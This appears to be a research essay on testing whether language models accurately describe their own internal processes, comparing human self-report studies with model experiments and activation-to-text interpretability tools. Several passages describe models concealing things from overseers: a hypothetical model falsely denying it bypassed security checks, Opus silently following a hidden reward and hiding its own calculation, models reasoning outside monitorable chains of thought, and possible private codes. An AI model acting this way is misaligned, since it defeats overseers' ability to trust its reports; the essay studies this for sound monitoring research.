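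A model that fails to notice an injection might still be able to describe its skills. People can't feel most of what happens in their brains, but they can report the intermediate steps when they multiply 17 by 45. Noticing interference and describing a method may depend on different information, just as noticing an injection and naming its content seem to.

To test how well a model describes a skill, researchers would need to change a step the model normally uses and ask about that step. For example, they could replace Haiku's "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features while it adds 36 and 59, then ask which two digits it combined. If Haiku still said 6 and 9, it would probably be reading the digits from the prompt, and its answer would be wrong about how it did that sum, even if it could reliably detect an injected concept such as "bread".

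## What the human record implies for standards and tests

If Haiku wrongly reported that it had combined 6 and 9, its defenders could reply that ball catchers and radiologists also misdescribe what they do. Some people would accept this reply because they think a model should not fail a test for making the mistakes people make. Others think human performance is the wrong standard when a model's report about itself is supposed to show that the model is safe. People and models may also differ too much for the comparison to help either side.

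### Excusing mistakes that people also make

The argument for leniency has some merit, because a test that most people would fail can't show that a model lacks something people have. Nobody concludes from the stocking experiment that shoppers have no self-knowledge, so it would be inconsistent to conclude that a model has none because it fails to mention a hint.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, come closest to this position, though they don't argue that human error excuses a model. They draw on theories that people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's, for instance by interpreting what they have just done. They take no stand on whether these theories are right about people, but they don't require a model to have more direct self-knowledge than the theories describe.

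Even so, Comșa and Shanahan don't accept a model's account just because a person might have given it. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Other steps were less clearly false. For example, it said it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in its first two lines did influence the later ones. They still concluded that the report was most likely an imitation of how people talk about their writing.

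Being lenient also requires knowing how well people do, which depends heavily on the task. People choosing homes accurately stated how much weight they gave each feature, while Farber's participants barely beat chance at naming what mattered most in their food choices. A moderately accurate model could look poor compared with the first group and excellent compared with the second.

Comparing a model with people can keep us from treating an ordinary mistake as deception, but it doesn't help us decide whether to believe what the model next says about itself.

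### When a report serves as safety evidence

Suppose a company asks a model that manages its servers whether it has bypassed any security checks, and the model's answer is no. The company needs to know how often such denials are false. The servers are no safer if people would give false denials just as often.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not discuss the human standard, but its approach fits this view. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well we can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model's description of itself is only one of those outputs, and the definition makes no allowance for human-like mistakes.

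We can trust people who describe their own methods inaccurately partly because others can check their work. A hospital can judge radiologists by the tumours they find and miss, even if they don't search in the order they claim. If nobody can check a model's work this way, its self-report has to be more reliable than a radiologist's.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also judge introspection by its practical use. They argue that introspection would be valuable because it would let us bypass external evaluators. If another model could work out the same facts from the same text, asking the first model about itself would be no different in practice from asking the other.

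One objection is that we sometimes rely on reports that nobody can check, as when doctors ask patients how much pain they are in and act on the answer. But a doctor knows that the patient's body resembles other human bodies, and that pain usually accompanies certain injuries and illnesses. We have much less background knowledge like this about a language model's states.

An imperfect report can still be useful. If a model falsely admits to bypassing a check, the company may waste an hour investigating, but if the model falsely denies bypassing one, the company may miss a break-in. A test meant to support safety decisions should therefore give separate error rates for admissions and denials, because a single accuracy figure could hide a large number of false denials.

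### How far people and models are comparable

Much of the human evidence about skills concerns the body. Speakers can feel the tongue touch the palate, and typists can feel their fingers move, but a language model has no such senses. Comșa and Shanahan point out that many philosophers don't count proprioception as introspection, because it depends on the body. People's mistakes about their tongues may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model should describe its activations. Experiments on mental arithmetic and on choosing between options are closer comparisons.

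Models have also learned from enormous numbers of human self-reports. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes the worry that a model can use patterns in its training text to produce what an introspecting person would say, and so "game" any test that relies on what it says. People also learn from others how to talk about themselves, but they have experiences to connect with the words, while a model can learn the words without having the state they describe.

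Researchers can also save a copy of a model, then inspect and rerun it in ways that would be impossible with a person. This is a reason to expect more from tests of models than from tests of people.

Because of these differences, the human record is more useful for designing tests than for setting pass marks. We can't use a correlation of 0.80 among people choosing homes to decide what a model should score, but an incorrect answer key will mislead researchers whether they are studying people or models.

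### What different definitions count as success

A pass mark also depends on what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, which requires a model's report to accurately describe an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. In their view, Gemini's account of writing its poem fails because there is no plausible causal connection of this kind.

To avoid simple imitation of human reports, the researchers also asked about the model's sampling temperature, a setting that people don't have. It controls how randomly the program picks the next token. The network gives each possible token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of being picked at a temperature of 0.5 but a 62% chance at a temperature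 of 2.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually responded that it didn't have one. After they told it that it did, in one example it correctly inferred that the temperature was low from how consistent and focused its recent responses had been. They counted this kind of inference as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the text, which in turn led to the answer.

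Song and colleagues object that a report can be accurate and partly caused by the state it describes without being introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly says whether they have a fever. This isn't introspection, since anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example of something people have privileged access to.

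Lindsey finds this definition "more compelling" than the lightweight one. In the concept injection experiments, a model must report an injected thought before mentioning the concept. This rule fits the definition, because an outsider who read the word "bread" could also guess that someone had injected it.

Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models each to write a sentence and then say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They varied the actual temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or one with no particular style. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Three of the four also answered "high" more often when the sentence was about an imaginary creature than when it was about an elephant.

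They then compared these answers with those of models that saw only the request and the sentence. Models had no advantage in judging their own sentences, and accuracy was no better than guessing. This shows that the models were going by the style of the text, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge. The program applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the network could detect it only through the words already chosen. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the outside judges ran at a temperature of 0, while a model that wrote its sentence at a high temperature also had to judge it at that temperature.

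The two definitions often disagree:

| What the model does | Lightweight definition | Privileged self-access |
|---|---|---|
| Says it carried the 1 because people say so, and happens to be right | Fails | Fails |
| Correctly infers its temperature from its own text | Passes | Fails, because another model could do the same |
| Correctly says which sentence's activations someone changed | Passes | Passes if the outsider sees only the text |
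| Takes risks because of fine-tuning, and says so | Passes if the learned tendency causes the report | Passes only if an outsider couldn't tell as cheaply from its choices |

The last row is based on an experiment that Lederman and Mahowald mention. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have tendencies such as taking risks, and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked.

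The stricter definition makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. In several experiments, a simple classifier that read a model's activations detected changes at least as well as the model did. If outsiders may use such a classifier, a model that correctly reports a change might not count as introspecting. A model could then stop counting as introspective because someone built a new tool, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The definition makes sense if we want to know whether asking the model is worthwhile, but it is a strange way to describe what happens inside the model. Researchers who use it need to say what outsiders may see and how much computing power they may use.

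Applied to people, the definition is also as strict as Nisbett and Wilson's test. A woman who really had noticed that the job applicant's academic record impressed her would not count as introspecting, because observers could guess the same thing. To find out whether a report describes a computation, it seems better to require a causal link between the two and to treat the comparison with an outsider as evidence of that link.

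Zakharova rejects the lightweight definition for different reasons, arguing that introspection gives a subject knowledge of itself and that a language model has no subject that lasts through the process. Different computers may handle successive steps of one conversation. When a model writes "I", it may be like an author writing a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination although the character doesn't exist. This objection matters a great deal if self-reports are treated as evidence of consciousness, but less for testing their accuracy, because "I carried the 1" can be a true or false account of a computation whether or not there is a subject.

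Zakharova also argues that someone who introspects can't be wrong about whose state it is. For example, you may be wrong about the cause of your pain, but not about whether you are the one feeling it. A model that judges temperature from text could make the same judgment about another model's text. Researchers can test for this kind of mistake. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections in many layers made models say that a different model had received the injection. But people make similar mistakes about their own behaviour. For example, they have claimed other people's accurate eye movements as their own.

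Finally, Zakharova objects that definitions based on self-monitoring include too much, because many machines monitor themselves. For example, a car's fuel light reports the fuel level accurately, and the fuel level causes the report, but nobody thinks the car is introspecting. Comșa and Shanahan's definition covers only language models, but that restriction doesn't explain why the same kind of causal link should count as introspection in a model and not in a car.

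### Requirements for a test

The human experiments suggest how researchers should test whether a model can describe, for example, how it adds two-digit numbers, and where such a test could go wrong.

In a test of introspection, the question, the answer and the measurement should all be at the same level of detail. Morris and colleagues found that people were much better at reporting how much each attribute mattered than at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Similarly, a model might correctly report which digits it used in a sum but not whether it carried. Researchers should score these as separate questions, since a good answer to one is not evidence about the other.

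The answer key needs checking too. Ayala and colleagues scored children's answers against the typical position of the tongue, so they may have marked some correct answers as wrong. Researchers who think a model looks up the last digit should change that step and see whether the sum changes as predicted. They should repeat this for each kind of sum in the test, because the model may not add them all in the same way. When there is no reliable key, researchers may be able to use the overlap Atkinson and colleagues measured between the parts used for choosing and those used for reporting, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the report. But this measure is not yet precise enough to certify a single report.

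A single question can miss much of what someone knows. Typists in Snyder and colleagues' study did much better when asked about one key at a time than when filling in a blank keyboard. Researchers should therefore ask a model open questions, multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, and questions that word the same step differently. They should choose the questions in advance and report all the results. With enough questions, a model that guesses will eventually do well on one, and researchers who report only that result may mistake it for hidden knowledge.

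A test of introspection should put the same questions to an outside observer. In the job applicant experiment, the readers' explanations looked less like introspection once observers who had never seen her file gave nearly the same ones. In a test about addition, the observer could be a very similar model that sees the problem and the answer but not the first model's activations. Both models should have had equal practice at the test. Otherwise, the first may do better only because it is used to the questions.

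Researchers should also ask the model how confident it is and score its confidence separately from its accuracy. Reed and colleagues' students were about equally confident about the trajectories they described best and worst. A model that is right 60% of the time but unsure whenever it is wrong may be more useful than one that is right 70% of the time and always certain. Psychologists measure how well confidence tracks correctness with a ratio called meta-*d*′/*d*′. It compares how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones with how well it could if it reflected all the evidence behind the answers. A score of 1 means it reflected all of that evidence.

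Asking for an explanation can change how a task is done. People who described the robber were worse at picking him out of a line-up, and a model told that it will have to explain its addition may switch to the method it will describe. Researchers should therefore also trace some sums in which the prompt never mentions an explanation, and check that the model uses the same method.

Finally, the test should include tasks the model does well. When the chick sexer Heimer Carlson only pointed to the bead, his answer was informative because his skill was not in doubt. If a model often gets its sums wrong, it may have no stable method to describe, in which case a poor description would be weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

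### Adding an outsider over longer periods

In August 2026, a post on an online forum argued that research on introspection in language models had dropped Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers. Its author had looked through 101 posts listed there under introspection, 22 of them about language models, and found no experiment on a model that included such a comparison. However, the search covered only that forum. Binder and colleagues had used other models as observers in 2024, and so had Song and colleagues in their experiment on temperature.

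The post proposed a test for a system that keeps memories from one conversation to the next. The system would predict which of two options it would choose in various future situations. Outsiders would make the same predictions after reading more of its past conversations than it remembered. Researchers would later put the system in those situations, without showing it any of the predictions, and compare its accuracy with the outsiders'. The author estimated a 65% chance that the system would be more accurate, but nobody had run the experiment.

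Researchers should hide the predictions from the system, which might otherwise choose an option just to match its own prediction. Giving outsiders more history also makes it harder for the system to beat them just by remembering what it did last time. But a win would show only that the system can predict its choices, so researchers would need other questions to test whether it can describe how it makes them.

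### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 200 two-choice questions about itself and gets 70% right, while an outside model gets 66% right. The four-point gap might be due to chance.

If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) ≈ 0.047,

or about 4.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −5 to 13 points, so the outsider could easily be the better of the two. With 2,000 questions and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the interval runs from roughly 1 to 7.

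But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. Some questions are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. The questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't show which model is better. A paired test therefore looks only at the questions where one was right and the other wrong. Here are two ways of getting exactly the same scores on 200 questions:

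| Result on a question | The models mostly miss the same questions | The models often miss different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 100 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 40 |
| Only the outsider right | 2 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 58 | 28 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |

If neither model were better, each question that separated them would be like a toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time, so the first pattern is some evidence that one model is better. Seventy-two tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 32 about 41% of the time, so the second pattern is hardly any evidence. If researchers publish only the two percentages, readers can't tell these cases apart.

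More questions help only if they differ enough from one another. If researchers turn 20 questions into 2,000 by changing a few words, the model may give the same right or wrong answer to every version of a question, and the standard error of 1.5 points will be much too small. Researchers should also make each answer correct about half of the time, so that a model gains nothing by always giving the same one.

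Even a reliable gap of four points would be small. If both models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the model describing itself would have known 40% of the answers and the outsider 32%, so most of what the model knew about itself could have come from information the outsider also had. To find out what only the model knows, researchers should include more questions where the obvious answer is wrong, like the one about a ball arriving at eye level.

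### Tools that turn activations into text

Researchers can train another system to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model to describe itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has become more urgent because more of a model's thinking may now not appear in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

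Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such tools, each from two modified copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives the activations at one token and describes them in English. The second receives only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the activations closely. On a scale where 0 means always giving the average activations and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

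This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reproductions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one case, the tool helped explain how Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculator to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer, which its reply left out. The researchers found support for this account when they traced the model's features, as others had done with Haiku's addition.

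The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured information that the model was using. They asked Opus for an odd number, but a line in its instructions showed that it would get a reward for an even one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took a description of its activations, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and had the second copy turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two results to Opus's activations, Opus gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

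But the descriptions also contain many false claims. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. False claims did not become less common as training improved the reproductions. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* states that most of the claims are implausible, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that most are at least somewhat related to the text.

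These checks cover only what the tool reports about the text, which anyone can read. Its reports that a model suspects it is taking a test can't be checked against a known answer, so the researchers changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious. The tool reported suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. Someone who saw only the text could produce the same pattern by judging how much it looked like a test. Changing the activations directly also had the expected effect, which would be harder for such a reader to match.

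Such tools therefore need checking by an outside observer as much as self-reports do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests of whether the descriptions contain known information, and they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all of them. They used the tests to compare versions of the tool, not to show that it could do something a reader of the text couldn't. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

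Another tool, the Jacobian lens, produces individual words instead of sentences. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output, averages this over many examples, and uses the result to read out the concepts the layer represents. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by sorting the activations into groups and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version was better at finding the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

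According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, Anthropic used the original lens to identify a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words and uses in multi-step reasoning, while other processing is more automatic. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's distinction between holding intermediate results in mind to multiply 17 by 45 and directly retrieving the answer to 3 + 4. If the resemblance is real, models should report intermediate results that the lens shows in the workspace better than steps that happen outside it. Researchers could test this by asking a model about both kinds of step in the same problem.
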